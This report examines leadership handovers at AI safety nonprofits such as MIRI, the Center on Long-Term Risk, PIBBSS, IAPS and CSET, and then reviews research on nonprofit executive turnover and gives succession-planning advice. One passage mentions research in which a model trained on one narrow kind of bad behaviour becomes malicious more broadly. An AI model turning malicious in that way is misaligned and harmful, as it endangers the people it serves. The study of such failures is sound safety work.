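Sandberg thinks FHI closed too early, but he sees some good in the fact that it didn't outlive its usefulness. Organisations can lose sight of their purpose and go on using money and people that newer ones need. He repeats a friend's suggestion that every organisation should close after 20 years and start again if it is still useful. Sandberg had just lost his institute and may have wanted to find comfort in the idea. Starting again would also be disruptive, because staff would need new contracts and funders would have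 to reconsider grants they were happy with. But with a fixed date, a board would have to ask whether the organisation should exist, which a comfortable board might otherwise never do.

Schmidt argues that nonprofits may lose their founders too early more often than too late. Her example is Steve Jobs, who was pushed out of Apple in 1985 and later returned and made it far more successful. But she also points out that Apple did well during his later absences because he had taught its staff to think as he did, which supports spreading a founder's judgement among staff more than leaving it with one person.

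A merger can also reduce dependence on one person's agenda. In June 2026, the alignment theory group Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to form a new nonprofit, Sequent. According to *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026), it will pursue several neglected lines of research at once. If one line fails or the person behind it leaves, Sequent should still have others, though nothing suggests that founder dependence was the reason for the merger.

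How much dependence on a founder is acceptable also varies with the work. A theory group of five can reasonably exist for as long as its founder's idea looks promising. MATS runs a training programme repeatedly, and hundreds of applicants and mentors plan around it, so closing it just because Kidd left would be much harder to justify.

The main danger in relying on a founder's judgement is that the founder is badly placed to notice when that judgement has become poor. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to 12 months, so ARC's board may soon have evidence about his judgement.

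## What happened when leaders changed?

Many chief executives leave because they take another job or decide that a colleague would lead the organization better. MIRI has the longest record of such handovers, with at least five leaders since 2004. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has been there the whole time.

### MIRI in 2015: a researcher takes over

Tyler Emerson ran the organisation from 2004 to 2009, moved it to the San Francisco Bay Area and recruited the investor Peter Thiel as a donor, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Michael Vassar was president from 2009 to 2012, and Luke Muehlhauser was executive director from 2011 to 2015.

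On 6 May 2015, Muehlhauser announced that he was leaving for a research job at GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective charities. Nate Soares replaced him on 1 June. Muehlhauser (2015) recalled in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* that he had been reluctant to give up research when the board asked him to run MIRI in 2011, so his stated reason for leaving is easy to believe.

Soares had been at MIRI for about a year. He had come from Google, written or co-written a dozen papers, and never held a professional leadership job. Muehlhauser praised his technical ability, his strategic thinking and how quickly he learned. The board unanimously supported the choice. Calling Soares "our top choice" suggests the board considered other people, but Muehlhauser doesn't mention an outside search.

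MIRI lost a researcher when Soares became its director. Muehlhauser warned that MIRI would need more researchers and more managers after he left and Soares changed jobs. In *I am Nate Soares, AMA*, a question-and-answer session that June, Soares said he expected to think much more about global coordination and academic contacts, and much less about particular mathematical problems.

Muehlhauser spent his last weeks at MIRI passing on what he had learned, and he remained a donor and adviser. MIRI's main line of research, Agent Foundations, continued as before. It is theoretical work on what it means for a system to reason and pursue goals well.

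### MIRI in 2023: one job becomes three

Soares led MIRI for eight years. In 2017 MIRI started a second research programme, which involved more engineering. By December 2020 he had concluded that this programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it. They spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, took over as chief executive in 2023. MIRI began a trial of the change in February, made it official in June and announced it publicly in October. The trial allowed MIRI to reverse the change quietly, but donors who gave that summer may not have known who was in charge.

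In an explanation published by MIRI, Soares called the leadership change largely "an enshrinement of the status quo", because Bourgon had been running the organisation day to day for years. Soares also wrote that morale had been low and that he, at least, hadn't seen many hopeful paths. New public interest in AI had since opened political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to use them.

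Bourgon said low morale was a reason for the change, even though it confirmed the status quo, because Soares had still been in charge and had therefore set the mood. Soares and Yudkowsky were open about their despair over humanity's chances, and Bourgon thought hearing this from both the chief executive and the founder had been hard on the organisation. He considered himself the better manager of people and hoped to raise morale.

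Bourgon gained more authority over decisions but no board seat. Soares, as president, stayed involved in strategy. Yudkowsky replaced Edwin Evans as chair of the board, and Evans stayed on as a member.

At MIRI, Alex Vermeer became chief operating officer and Jimmy Rintjema became chief financial officer. Both had already been doing much of the work. Promoting people this way is about as safe as a handover can be, but it brings in few new ideas. That may be why MIRI also hired two senior managers, Gretta Duleba for communications and Lisa Thiergart for research.

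The board gave Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky separate research budgets, on top of the research that MIRI funded as a whole. Each could fund the work he believed in, and Bourgon didn't have to begin his new job by overruling his predecessor and the founder. But separate budgets only work for projects that can run side by side, and an organisation that wants to tell governments what to do about AI needs a single message.

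### What MIRI has done since

In January 2024, MIRI published its new strategy under Bourgon's name (MIRI, 2024). The strategy's main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more capable than people. Policy and communications would probably take priority over research, because MIRI no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time.

Thiergart disagreed, and MIRI printed her objection in a footnote. She thought research was what MIRI did best in the medium to long term. She wanted MIRI to aim technical arguments at regulators, government science advisers and decision-makers in AI companies, who she expected would have more impact than new laws in the next one to three years. Few chief executives would publish a new manager's dissent in their first strategy statement. The footnote shows that she could speak openly, but doesn't establish whether she could change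 the decision.

A year after the official handover, people lost their jobs because of the new strategy. MIRI (2024) announced in June that it was "parting ways" with the Agent Foundations team. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce results in time. MIRI's leaders considered but decided against giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship with its own restricted funding.

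Abram Demski (2024), one of the researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. By then he had been out of work for a little over a month. The decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and then he had to look for grants and jobs. His facts don't contradict MIRI's, but the official notice leaves out the burden that the long deliberation put on the people it concerned.

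The new strategy also put MIRI's income in doubt, because in late 2024 it didn't know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research would pay for communications and policy (MIRI, 2024). But it projected that it would end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years, thanks to large gifts in 2020 and 2021, lower spending and a rising stock market. These reserves gave Bourgon about two and a half years as chief executive before he had to run a public fundraiser.

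That fundraiser, in December 2025, raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target. MIRI estimates that about 350 donors took part, of whom 195 were new. The 155 returning donors gave 62% of the individual donations, or about $7,200 each, roughly twice the average for new donors. Some earlier supporters had evidently accepted the change of direction. MIRI still expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, until two large gifts arrived early that year. The larger one, from Dustin Moskovitz, was almost three times the fundraiser's total.

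These gifts don't show how much donors trust Bourgon, because Soares and Yudkowsky had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list and led to interviews with millions of views. According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, producing and promoting the book cost far more than any income from it. But the book made the president and the chair much better known than the chief executive. Soares would probably have found it harder to write and promote a book while running the organisation, so the handover may have indirectly helped MIRI raise money.

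Bourgon has done public work too, taking part in one of the US Senate's forums on AI in 2023 and testifying to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in 2025. All three leaders still speak for the organisation. In autumn 2026, MIRI published a piece by its researcher Aaron Scher that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky had endorsed on its behalf.

Bourgon probably did not cause MIRI's change of direction. MIRI dates its main changes of strategy to about 2003, about 2006, 2013, 2017 and 2023, and only the last fell in a year when the leader changed. Yudkowsky was there for all of them, and several followed from changes in his beliefs. In 2023, he and Soares gave up on their research plans before the organisation chose a chief executive who suited a different plan.

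### A director who no longer believed in the plan

The Center on Long-Term Risk works to prevent s-risks, which are futures with suffering on an astronomical scale. Its executive director, Jesse Clifton, stepped down in January 2025 because he had come to doubt that anyone could tell whether this work did more good than harm.

Clifton (2025) called his position "cluelessness", a philosophical term by which he meant that we don't even know whether an attempt to reduce s-risks should be expected to lower or raise the total amount of suffering. For example, research that makes AI systems better at bargaining might prevent a disastrous conflict between them, or it might help a malicious system get its way. Somebody who can't say which is more likely has no reason to expect the research to help overall.

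The other three members of the centre's conceptual research team had reached a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Clifton concluded that it made no sense for him to lead the organisation.

Clifton's resignation spared the board a difficult decision. A board that supports the mission can hardly keep a chief executive who doesn't, but the people who had studied the question most closely agreed with him. The board could have asked an outside philosopher to examine the argument, or considered whether the charity should continue at all. It is unclear whether the board did either.

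Two insiders shared the job after Clifton. Tristan Cook, who led the community team, became managing director, and Mia Taylor, who led the empirical research team, became interim research director. Both had first come to the centre as summer fellows. Clifton stayed part-time, mainly to help with the handover, and spent the rest of his time making grants for animal welfare and AI at Polaris Ventures.

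Taylor had said from the start that she would spend four months exploring other options before committing herself. She left in August. Cook stayed on as managing director, and Niels Warncke took over the empirical research. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) reported at the end of the year that departures in 2024 and 2025 had significantly affected its community work and that it had cut back to essentials. Some people left before Clifton did, so his resignation can't explain all of the departures.

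The centre's research fared better. It contributed to the original paper on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can become malicious much more generally. It also led work on a simple way to prevent this, and OpenAI and Anthropic both followed up on research in the area. The centre was seeking $400,000 for 2026, partly to hire one to three empirical researchers and a community coordinator, while keeping a year's spending in reserve.

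Clifton's argument influenced the strategy even though the board rejected his conclusion. Cook and Taylor promised to take it seriously, and the centre now studies how to tell whether an intervention is likely to backfire and what would show that it is time to act. This is a sensible use of a departing leader's doubts, but his successors had agreed to run the organisation before they started this work, so they would find it awkward to conclude that he was right.

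### A founder leaves and a board arrives

PIBBSS runs fellowships that bring researchers from other fields into AI safety. Its co-founder Nora Ammann led it from 2021 until 2024, when she took a job on the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. She wrote in *New Executive Team & Board* that she hadn't considered leaving until the programme's head encouraged her to apply.

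She and her colleagues prepared for the change before announcing it. Dušan Nešić had run operations for about two years and continued to do so. Lucas Teixeira, who had joined a little over eight months earlier, took charge of research. The two formed a joint executive team, so PIBBSS didn't have to find one person who could do both jobs.

PIBBSS set up a board at the same time, with Ammann and four other members. Most advice on governance would suggest doing this earlier. While Ammann was in charge, no board of this kind could question her decisions, and the new board's first task was to supervise two people who had never run the organisation. Still, a founder's departure is a good time to create a board, because new leaders need somebody to consult and have no long-standing habits to defend.

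Ammann's seat has the same advantages and drawbacks for her successors as Gergő Gáspár's seat at ENAIS, but she has only one of five votes, so she can't block a change alone.

### A co-founder moves to strategy, then leaves

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) appointed Jenny Marron as executive director in 2025. She had joined in October 2024 as director of policy and engagement, after working at the White House National Security Council and the State Department. Peter Wildeford, the co-founder, moved from chief advisory executive to chief strategy officer. IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron* said he would guide the institute's long-term vision and research priorities, while Zoe Williams became managing director and ran its daily operations.

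Marron took the top job with a founder above or beside her on strategy and a colleague below her on operations. She was responsible for the mission, outside partnerships and contact with government, which suited her experience. The announcement doesn't name an outgoing executive director, so it isn't clear whose job she took over or how much of it was new.

Wildeford is now head of policy at the AI Policy Network, which seeks bipartisan support for US AI legislation, and MATS's *Peter Wildeford* lists IAPS as a former position. If the arrangement was meant to keep the founder's judgement inside the organisation, it did so for well under two years. It may still have been useful, because Marron could consult him while she learned the job.

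IAPS later hired Leigh Nolan, who had spent 14 years in national security posts in the US government, as policy director. Her appointment from outside is a concrete sign that IAPS could still attract experienced people. Marron (2025), in *IAPS 2025 Year in Review*, also reported a significant expansion of its research, policy work and public presence, though as the new chief executive she had an incentive to describe her first months favourably.

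### Nine months as interim director

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In September 2025 Helen Toner replaced Dewey Murdick, who had led it for nearly five years. Toner had helped found the centre in 2019 and was its director of strategy. She was one of the four OpenAI board members who dismissed Sam Altman.

CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025) praises Murdick's leadership but gives no reason for his departure. He stayed at Georgetown as a professor of the practice, according to Georgetown University's *Dewey Murdick*. A university can offer a departing director another post, which a small independent nonprofit seldom can. That makes it easier for a director to step down and for the university to suggest it, so his new job doesn't show whether leaving was his idea or the university's.

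Toner was still interim director when she testified to a Senate committee in April 2026. She became the permanent director in June, nine months after taking over. Murdick joined CSET as its first director of data science. He was also interim director before he led it permanently, according to CNAS's *Dr. Dewey Murdick*. An interim period gives the university time to search and to watch an insider do the job, but a funder or a senior recruit may prefer to wait until they know who will be in charge.

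In an interview with CSET when she was appointed, Toner set out research plans for the next few years rather than presenting herself as a caretaker, and said the mission would stay the same. She wanted to keep Murdick's practice of letting researchers disagree in public instead of adopting a single view for the whole centre. She had helped to write the original strategy, which makes this kind of continuity easier.

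### Two changes in 2026

The Center for Humane Technology works on the harm that social media and AI can do to society. Daniel Barcay, a former technology executive, became its executive director in March 2024 (The Org, *Daniel Barcay*). Julie Guirado has since taken over and now leads its strategy (Center for Humane Technology, *Julie Guirado*), so Barcay held the job for about two years. It is not clear why he left or how long the two overlapped.

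The Cooperative AI Foundation appointed Brigit Goebelbecker as its first CEO, starting in October 2026. Until then it had a managing director and a research director. Goebelbecker came from the UK AI Security Institute, where she had worked on strategy for two years while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. Gillian Hadfield, the chair of the foundation's trustees, wanted it to "accelerate and scale its efforts" (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*).

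Goebelbecker came from outside the foundation but was not new to AI safety. The research director, Lewis Hammond, stayed, so she can concentrate on building the organisation while he oversees the science. If the two disagree about which research to fund, she presumably decides as chief executive, although he has known the field and the foundation for much longer. MIRI dealt with this question by using separate budgets.

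### The handovers compared

| Handover | Outgoing leader's tenure | Reason given | Successor | Overlap | Predecessor's later role | About a year on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2015 | 2011 to 2015 | Research job elsewhere | Insider, about 1 year there | 26 days after the announcement | Adviser and donor | Same strategy; staff and funding not clear |
| MIRI, 2023 | 8 years | Bourgon already ran daily work and suited new political openings; low morale | Insider, over 10 years there | About 4 months' trial, and Soares stayed | President and board member | Policy and communications first; one research team gone, new teams growing; about 2 years' reserves |
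| PIBBSS, 2024 | About 3 years | Job at ARIA | Two insiders | Not clear | Board member | Not clear |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025 | About 5 years in leadership | Doubts about the mission | Two insiders | Part-time stay, length not clear | Part-time there, part-time at Polaris Ventures | Clearer research focus; one successor and other staff gone; seeking $400,000 |
| IAPS, 2025 | Not clear | Growth | Insider, about 1 year there | Co-founder stayed at first | Chief strategy officer, then AI Policy Network | Reported growth; new policy director; funding not clear |
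| CSET, 2025 | Nearly 5 years | None | Insider, about 6 years there | Not clear | Professor at Georgetown | Same mission; Toner permanent; staff and funding not clear |
| Center for Humane Technology, 2026 | About 2 years | Not clear | Not clear | Not clear | Not clear | Too early |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026 | New post | Growth | Outsider | Not applicable | Not applicable | Too early |

The last column is the weakest because only MIRI has published enough for an outsider to follow its finances through a handover. The table also leaves out any organisation that fell apart without explanation after its leader left, so it can't show how often handovers fail.

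### Who wrote the announcements

Muehlhauser, Ammann and Clifton each announced their own departure. Duleba wrote MIRI's 2023 announcement with help from Bourgon, who was taking over. IAPS, CSET and the Cooperative AI Foundation announced their own leadership changes. None of these documents comes from a board member who wanted a different successor or from a dissatisfied funder.

People who announce a leader's departure have good reasons to be kind. The departing leader needs references, the successor needs donors to stay calm, and the two will keep meeting in a small field. An attractive new job is the easiest explanation to publish, and it may well be true, but readers can't tell from it whether the leader would have looked for another job if the old one had been going well.

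An example from outside AI safety shows how much a departure notice can omit. Jean Innes resigned in 2025 as chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, after about two years. She called it "a great honour" to have led the institute and said it was the right time for new leadership. BusinessCloud reported that her resignation followed months of internal unrest, and that a government minister had warned the institute it could lose £100 million of public funding unless it did much more defence work. Readers of her statement would not have known that a main funder had pressed for a change of direction shortly before she left, though this pressure doesn't prove that the minister forced her out.

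Clifton's notice deserves more trust than most because it was against his interest. He told donors that the organisation he had led might be doing no good, and named the colleagues who agreed with him. Soares's remarks about morale were also unflattering to him. When a notice contains nothing awkward, later evidence is a better guide, such as what former staff say, the next year's financial accounts and whether the people named still hold the jobs it announced.

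### What the cases have in common

Insiders took over in six of the seven handovers where the successor's background is clear. Insiders can start quickly, and senior managers from outside are hard to find. But the insiders' time at their organisations varied widely. Bourgon had been at MIRI for more than a decade, while Teixeira had been at PIBBSS for eight months. Someone who has been at an organisation for less than a year knows little more about it than a good outside candidate could learn in a few months, so a board gains less by skipping an open search than it may think.

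Most of the departing leaders kept a role. Muehlhauser advised, Soares became president, Ammann joined the board, Clifton worked part-time and Wildeford took charge of strategy. This probably made the changes smoother, but it means few of these cases show how an organisation does without its former leader. Paul Christiano's continued work with the Alignment Research Center raised the same problem. Keeping a former leader also gives successors less freedom, especially at MIRI, where the former chief executive helps judge the current one.

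The announced arrangements often didn't last. Taylor left the Center on Long-Term Risk within eight months, Wildeford moved on from IAPS, and METR's division of responsibilities between Emma Abele and Beth Barnes had ended in practice after ten months. MIRI's arrangement has lasted more than three years. Unlike the others, it mostly described how people already worked, and MIRI had tried it for four months before making it official. Such a trial takes little effort, and other organisations with an obvious internal candidate could copy it.

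Splitting the job also reduces the damage when one successor leaves. The Center on Long-Term Risk still had a managing director after Taylor left, and a staff member could take over her team. But an organisation with two leaders is also more likely to have one resign.

Two organisations, MIRI in 2023 and the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025, changed strategy when they changed leader. In both, beliefs changed first and prompted the change of leader. A new chief executive therefore won't necessarily fix a direction the board is unhappy with. An insider may carry on with the old plan, as Soares did for his first two years, and a founder who stays may have more influence over the next plan than the new chief executive.

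## How often do nonprofit leaders leave, and how is a handover prepared?

Nobody has counted how often AI safety organisations change their chief executive, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no systematic data on the field's supply of leaders. The best figures cover charities in general, most of which do very different work.

### How often leaders leave

Stewart (2016), in *Exploring Nonprofit Executive Turnover*, compared the chief executives' names on the Form 990s of 2,000 American nonprofits in the arts, health and human services. Between 2005 and 2012, 441 of them (22%) changed leader at least once, or about 3% a year. Stewart also interviewed the new chief executives of 40 nonprofits, whose predecessors had served an average of 10.6 years.

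These figures seem inconsistent. If only 3% of leaders left each year, the average leader would stay for more than 30 years. An average stay of 10.6 years implies that about 9% leave each year. Some leadership changes may be missing from the filings, and 40 organisations is a small sample.

Canadian charities report more frequent changes. According to Charity Insights Canada Project's *Planning for Tomorrow*, 28% had one change in senior leadership between 2022 and 2025, and another 11% had several. This amounts to at least 50 changes per 100 charities in about four years, or more than 12% a year. However, "senior leadership" may include people below the chief executive.

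A reasonable guess is therefore that about 10% of ordinary charities change leader each year. At that rate, around 40% would do so within five years. Leaders' own plans suggest a higher figure. Stewart cites a 2011 survey by CompassPoint, which trains nonprofit leaders, in which 67% of American chief executives planned to leave within five years. Some probably stayed longer than they intended.

The averages include many short stays. A quarter of Stewart's interviewees had replaced someone who stayed less than three years. She describes four of those predecessors as "rebound" executives, whom the organisation hired after a long-serving leader left but never really accepted. An AI safety group replacing its founder runs the same risk.

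### Few organisations have a written plan

In 2021, 29% of the American nonprofits that BoardSource surveyed had a written succession plan, according to Volunteering Queensland. An earlier BoardSource survey found 27%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City.

The true share is probably lower, because BoardSource's respondents may care more than most about governance. Its latest survey was open to any nonprofit chief executive or board chair, and those who completed it received a governance toolkit (*Survey collection*, 2026).

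Other surveys have found succession plans about half as often. Five of the 38 organisations (13%) that answered Stewart's question had one. The Cronkite School, a journalism school in Arizona, also found 13% among nonprofit news organisations, many of which had only recently outgrown the start-up phase. Among Canadian charities, the share was 12% in 2023 and 13% in 2026. About a fifth of them said in each year from 2023 to 2026 that they were working on a plan. If most of those had finished, the share with a plan would have risen much faster.

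Of the Canadian charities, 42% said they lacked the time or resources to write a plan, and 31% said they were too small to need a formal one. But a small organisation may need a plan more than a large one does, because it has fewer people who could take over at short notice. A two-page plan would suit its size.

### Why leaders leave

Faunalytics' *Why Did You Quit?* reports on a survey of 16 people who had left the top job at an animal advocacy organisation within the previous five years. Six of them also gave interviews. They could choose several reasons for leaving:

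- Ten were burnt out or too tired to continue.
- Seven felt they weren't making enough of a difference.
- Six lacked support from their board.

All six leaders who complained about their board were running an organisation that someone else had founded. Judging by the percentages, the sample contained ten such leaders and six founders. Five of the ten reported harassment or discrimination by someone involved in the organisation, while none of the founders did. One interviewee described a founder who kept changing the strategy and had staff work on his personal projects, and said the board refused to discuss it.

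A sample of sixteen people from another movement can't show how common these problems are in AI safety. Faunalytics also had no comparison group of leaders who stayed, and those leaders may have been just as tired. But the difference between founders and their successors is large, and it matters here because many AI safety organisations have yet to appoint a chief executive from outside the founding team.

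Some of the causes are within a board's control. More than half of the former leaders had wanted to spend less time on operations, and 69% had wanted more time for strategy. A board can pay for an operations manager before the chief executive is exhausted, and can tell candidates how much of the job is administration.

Stewart's interviews suggest that dismissals are fairly common. Of 38 departures, ten were dismissals, eight of them for wrongdoing. Two more were involuntary retirements, and six followed a mutual agreement between the board and the chief executive. Only five people left for another job. Attractive new jobs are much more prominent in AI safety organisations' announcements. The difference may be real, since these organisations are younger and their staff are in demand. It may also arise because the successors Stewart interviewed for research could be franker than an organisation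 writing for its donors.

### Does a change of leader do harm?

Nonprofits' spending fell by about 4% on average after a change of chief executive, but their finances didn't become less stable, according to Stewart's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Context, Moderators, and Implications of Executive Turnover in Nonprofit Organizations* (2023). For an organisation that spends $5 million a year, a 4% fall is $200,000, or roughly the cost of one senior post.

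The new leader may not have caused the fall, because boards often replace a chief executive when things are already going badly. In another study, of 998 American nonprofits and with Stewart as lead author, those with falling spending were more likely to look for a new leader, according to NC State's *Study: Reduced Performance Triggers Turnover for Nonprofit Executives*. A decline that appears in a simple before-and-after comparison may therefore have begun under the old leader.

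Researchers who study companies avoid this problem by looking at deaths, because falling profits rarely cause them. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2010) used Danish data on the deaths of chief executives and of their close relatives. A chief executive who has just lost a spouse or child usually stays in the job but gives it less attention, so these cases show the leader's effect without a change of leader. Companies did worse after both kinds of death, but not after the death of a board member.

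But the effect of losing a leader varies a great deal. *Heterogeneous CEO Death Effects* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2026) found that the stock market's reaction to a chief executive's death predicted the company's later performance. Deaths of old chief executives tended to raise a company's value. The paper concludes that chief executives matter, but that many of them reduce their companies' value. Nonprofit boards can't use a share price to judge whether their leader does the same.

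A change of leader may hurt an organization's performance at first even if it does no lasting damage. *CEO succession, strategic change, and post-succession performance* (Schepker, Kim and colleagues, 2017) is a meta-analysis of research on companies, covering 13,578 changes of chief executive. Performance fell in the short term, but the change itself had no significant direct effect in the long term. Insiders changed strategy less than outsiders, and their companies did better in the long term. But companies in trouble may be more likely to choose an outsider, which would make outsiders look worse than they are. Whether the old chief executive had been forced out made no difference.

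This research gives a board some reason to expect a few difficult months rather than a collapse. But the nonprofits in Stewart's sample were 22 years old on average, and a five-year-old group with one main funder could lose much more than 4% of its budget.

### The emergency plan

An emergency plan covers the first weeks after a chief executive dies, falls ill or leaves suddenly. A 20-person organisation can write one in a day or two. It should settle:

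- Deputy: who takes over, who is next in line, and what the deputy may spend or sign without asking the board.
- Bank: at least two people besides the chief executive who can approve payments and run the payroll.
- Passwords: emergency access for the deputy and one board member, including any login codes that normally go to the chief executive's phone.
- Funders: a list of grants, renewal dates and contacts, and who will call each funder.
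- Announcements: who writes the message, who tells staff and who tells everyone else.

The questions about announcements come from GrantStation's *Why Succession Planning Should Be Your Next Priority*. The Kansas City Fed offers free templates for succession plans. Little research tests whether emergency plans work, but Stewart's interviews show what can happen without one. Five of the organisations she studied went more than a month between chief executives without appointing an interim leader. They gave the work to other staff or board members, or didn't assign it to anyone.

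A plan can also fail because nobody has tested it. A bank may take weeks to accept a new signatory, so a deputy with full authority on paper could still be unable to pay the staff. The chief executive's next holiday is a good time to test whether the deputy can run the payroll, approve a payment and log in to the main accounts without help. The deputy should also meet the main funder at least once a year, because donors may not know a deputy who handles internal operations.

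### An interim leader or a permanent one?

Seventeen of Stewart's 40 organisations used an interim chief executive, and these were more likely than the others to lose staff. She suggests that the handover may have taken longer or that the interim leader may have been told to remove people. These organisations may also have been in more trouble to begin with. Stewart cites research on companies which found that performance may weaken under an interim leader, but that an interim leader can help after a forced departure.

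An interim appointment makes most sense after a death or a dismissal, when the board needs time to work out what kind of leader it wants. If a founder is leaving on good terms and the board already trusts an internal candidate, an interim appointment only adds an extra change of leader.

The board should say at the start whether the interim leader may apply for the permanent job. Outside candidates could assume the decision has already been made if the interim leader may apply, but the best insider might refuse to stand in if that rules them out. The board should also set an end date for the interim role. A board member who takes over temporarily can find it hard to stop managing, as some of Stewart's interviewees had seen.

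### The search

Of the 40 new chief executives Stewart studied, 13 came from inside the organisation and 19 from another nonprofit in the same field. Only two came from business. Twelve boards hired a recruitment firm, and all of them chose an outsider, often someone a board member already knew.

Internal successors have a better record than outsiders. The Bridgespan Group, a consultancy for nonprofits, studied founders' departures through a survey, interviews and a random sample of 2,000 organisations that included 106 such departures. It reported in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that internal successors were far less likely to fail within three years. Schepker and colleagues found a similar advantage in companies. But these are averages, and an organisation of 20 people may have only one or two plausible internal candidates. Spending a month comparing them with outsiders is a small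 burden and gives whoever is chosen more authority.

The founder shouldn't run the search for a successor. At the Drucker Institute, which applies the management writer Peter Drucker's ideas, the founding director and the insider he had chosen to succeed him took a detailed handover plan to the board's chair for quick approval. The chair made them wait while the board discussed whether and how to make the change. The insider still got the job, but with the board involved in the decision.

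Searches also go wrong when boards hide bad news. One of Stewart's interviewees learned soon after starting that his charity owed the government $4 million in overpayments made under his predecessor. Five years later, the charity was still struggling to meet its payroll. He suspected that boards withhold such problems from candidates for fear of failing to recruit anyone. Finalists should see the accounts, the grant renewal dates and any open disputes before they accept.

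Another of Stewart's interviewees criticised boards for expecting a new leader to fix problems that began long before they arrived. The board should ask what it did to cause those problems, particularly if the last two leaders left quickly. Before announcing its choice, it should also speak to any internal candidate it turned down. Several new leaders faced resentment from staff who had wanted a colleague to get the job.

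### The overlap

An overlap lets the new chief executive put questions to the outgoing one. In Stewart's sample, 62% of organisations lost staff after the change, through resignations, dismissals or both. This was less common where the two leaders got on well or the old one kept a role. Good relations may have kept people in their jobs, or healthy organisations may have had both good relations and contented staff.

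One of Stewart's interviewees thought the outgoing leader should be available "to the incoming but not to the whole organization". This is good advice, but old habits make it hard to follow. Right To Play, a Canadian charity that teaches children through games, put its founder, Johann Koss, and his successor, Kevin Frey, in adjoining offices. Staff found this very difficult. Koss agreed to spend less time there, and the charity turned his office into a lounge. At the Drucker Institute, the founding director gave up his office and came in only once every six to eight weeks.

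In a small organisation, a month or two of close contact between the founder and successor is probably enough, followed by occasional calls at the successor's request. The founder should spend some of that time writing down informal promises to funders, staff and partners. They should also agree on the exact day when the successor takes over the founder's authority to make decisions.

### Handing over the funders

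Nonprofit Quarterly points out that funders will inevitably ask whether a successor can do what the founder did. Bridgespan recommends transferring responsibility for staff and the board immediately, and donor relationships more gradually. The founding director of the Drucker Institute, for example, kept talking to donors but brought his successor into the conversations. Bridgespan based this advice on interviews and didn't test it against other approaches.

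A gradual transfer of a donor relationship might take three meetings. The founder leads the first, the successor leads the second with the founder present, and the successor goes to the third alone. Some of Stewart's interviewees used early meetings to build trust and didn't ask for money. An AI safety group with a renewal due soon can't wait long before asking, so it should start the introductions early.

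A donor may be loyal to the founder's favourite project rather than to the organisation. One new chief executive in Stewart's study closed a programme his predecessor had started, because it didn't fit the charity's purpose and couldn't pay for itself. He lost her friendship, her donations and her contacts' donations. Before the founder leaves, the successor should find out which gifts depend on which projects.

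### What the founder does next

Founders who leave the top job often stay involved. Bridgespan sorted founders' departures into four kinds:

| Kind of departure | Share |
|---|---|
| The board forced the founder out | 24% |
| The founder left completely, on good terms | 31% |
| The founder took a substantial role on the staff or board | 23% |
| The founder took a light role, such as adviser or consultant | 22% |

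Bridgespan found that handovers were most successful when an internal successor took over and the founder stayed in another role. It judged success by income growth, whether the successor stayed and the organisations' own ratings. Three quarters of the organisations that kept their founder thought the benefits justified the complications.

This doesn't prove that keeping a founder helps, because founders are more likely to stay when they like the successor and the organisation is doing well. Faunalytics' results suggest the opposite, but they may reflect the opposite bias, since everyone in that survey had quit. Five of Stewart's interviewees also described former leaders who had arranged to keep the job in some form.

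The role a founder takes after stepping down seems to matter. Wendy Kopp, who founded the American charity Teach For America, became chair of its board when she stopped running it, and later called this a mistake. The board needed a strong chair, but if she asserted herself, she risked overshadowing the new leaders. Being chair also made her their boss, when she thought she would have been most useful as a mentor.

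A founder who stays should have a specific task, an end date and no authority over staff, and the successor should be able to refuse the arrangement. Right To Play wrote down who was responsible for what and agreed that disputes would go to the chair, then a committee, then the full board. Koss says none reached the board. If the founder keeps a board seat, Faunalytics suggests limiting how many proposals they can make or requiring the chief executive's support for each one. That seems too formal for a board of five, where a fixed one-year term might work better.

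### A six-month timetable

Suppose the founder of a 20-person AI safety nonprofit wants to leave in six months, and the nonprofit's main grant is due for renewal in month five. The funder needs at least eight weeks to decide, so the nonprofit should apply by the start of month three. The board won't have finished an open search by then, but it can describe the search process in the application and send the successor's name a few weeks later.

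| Month | Board | Founder and successor | Funders and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Appoints three members to run the search, approves an emergency plan and works out the last date for an orderly closure | Founder lists contacts, promises and deadlines | Chair and founder call the main funder and tell staff the same day; they ask whether the current grant could run three months longer |
| 2 | Advertises the job and interviews insiders and outsiders on the same terms | Founder makes no new commitments that run past month six; deputy drafts the renewal with the founder | Deputy joins a call with the main funder; chair updates staff every two weeks |
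| 3 | Interviews finalists, shows them the accounts and votes by the end of the month | Founder advises on candidates but has no vote | The application goes in at the start of the month and the successor's name at the end |
| 4 | Approves a written agreement on the founder's remaining work | Successor takes charge; founder moves out of the office | Successor leads a meeting with the main funder, with the founder present |
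| 5 | Reviews the cash position every week | Successor prepares a smaller budget in case the grant is late; founder answers the successor's questions | Main funder decides; successor meets the other funders |
| 6 | Meets without the successor or founder, then tells the successor how things are going | Founder leaves or starts a limited role with an end date | Successor tells staff and funders the plan for the next year |

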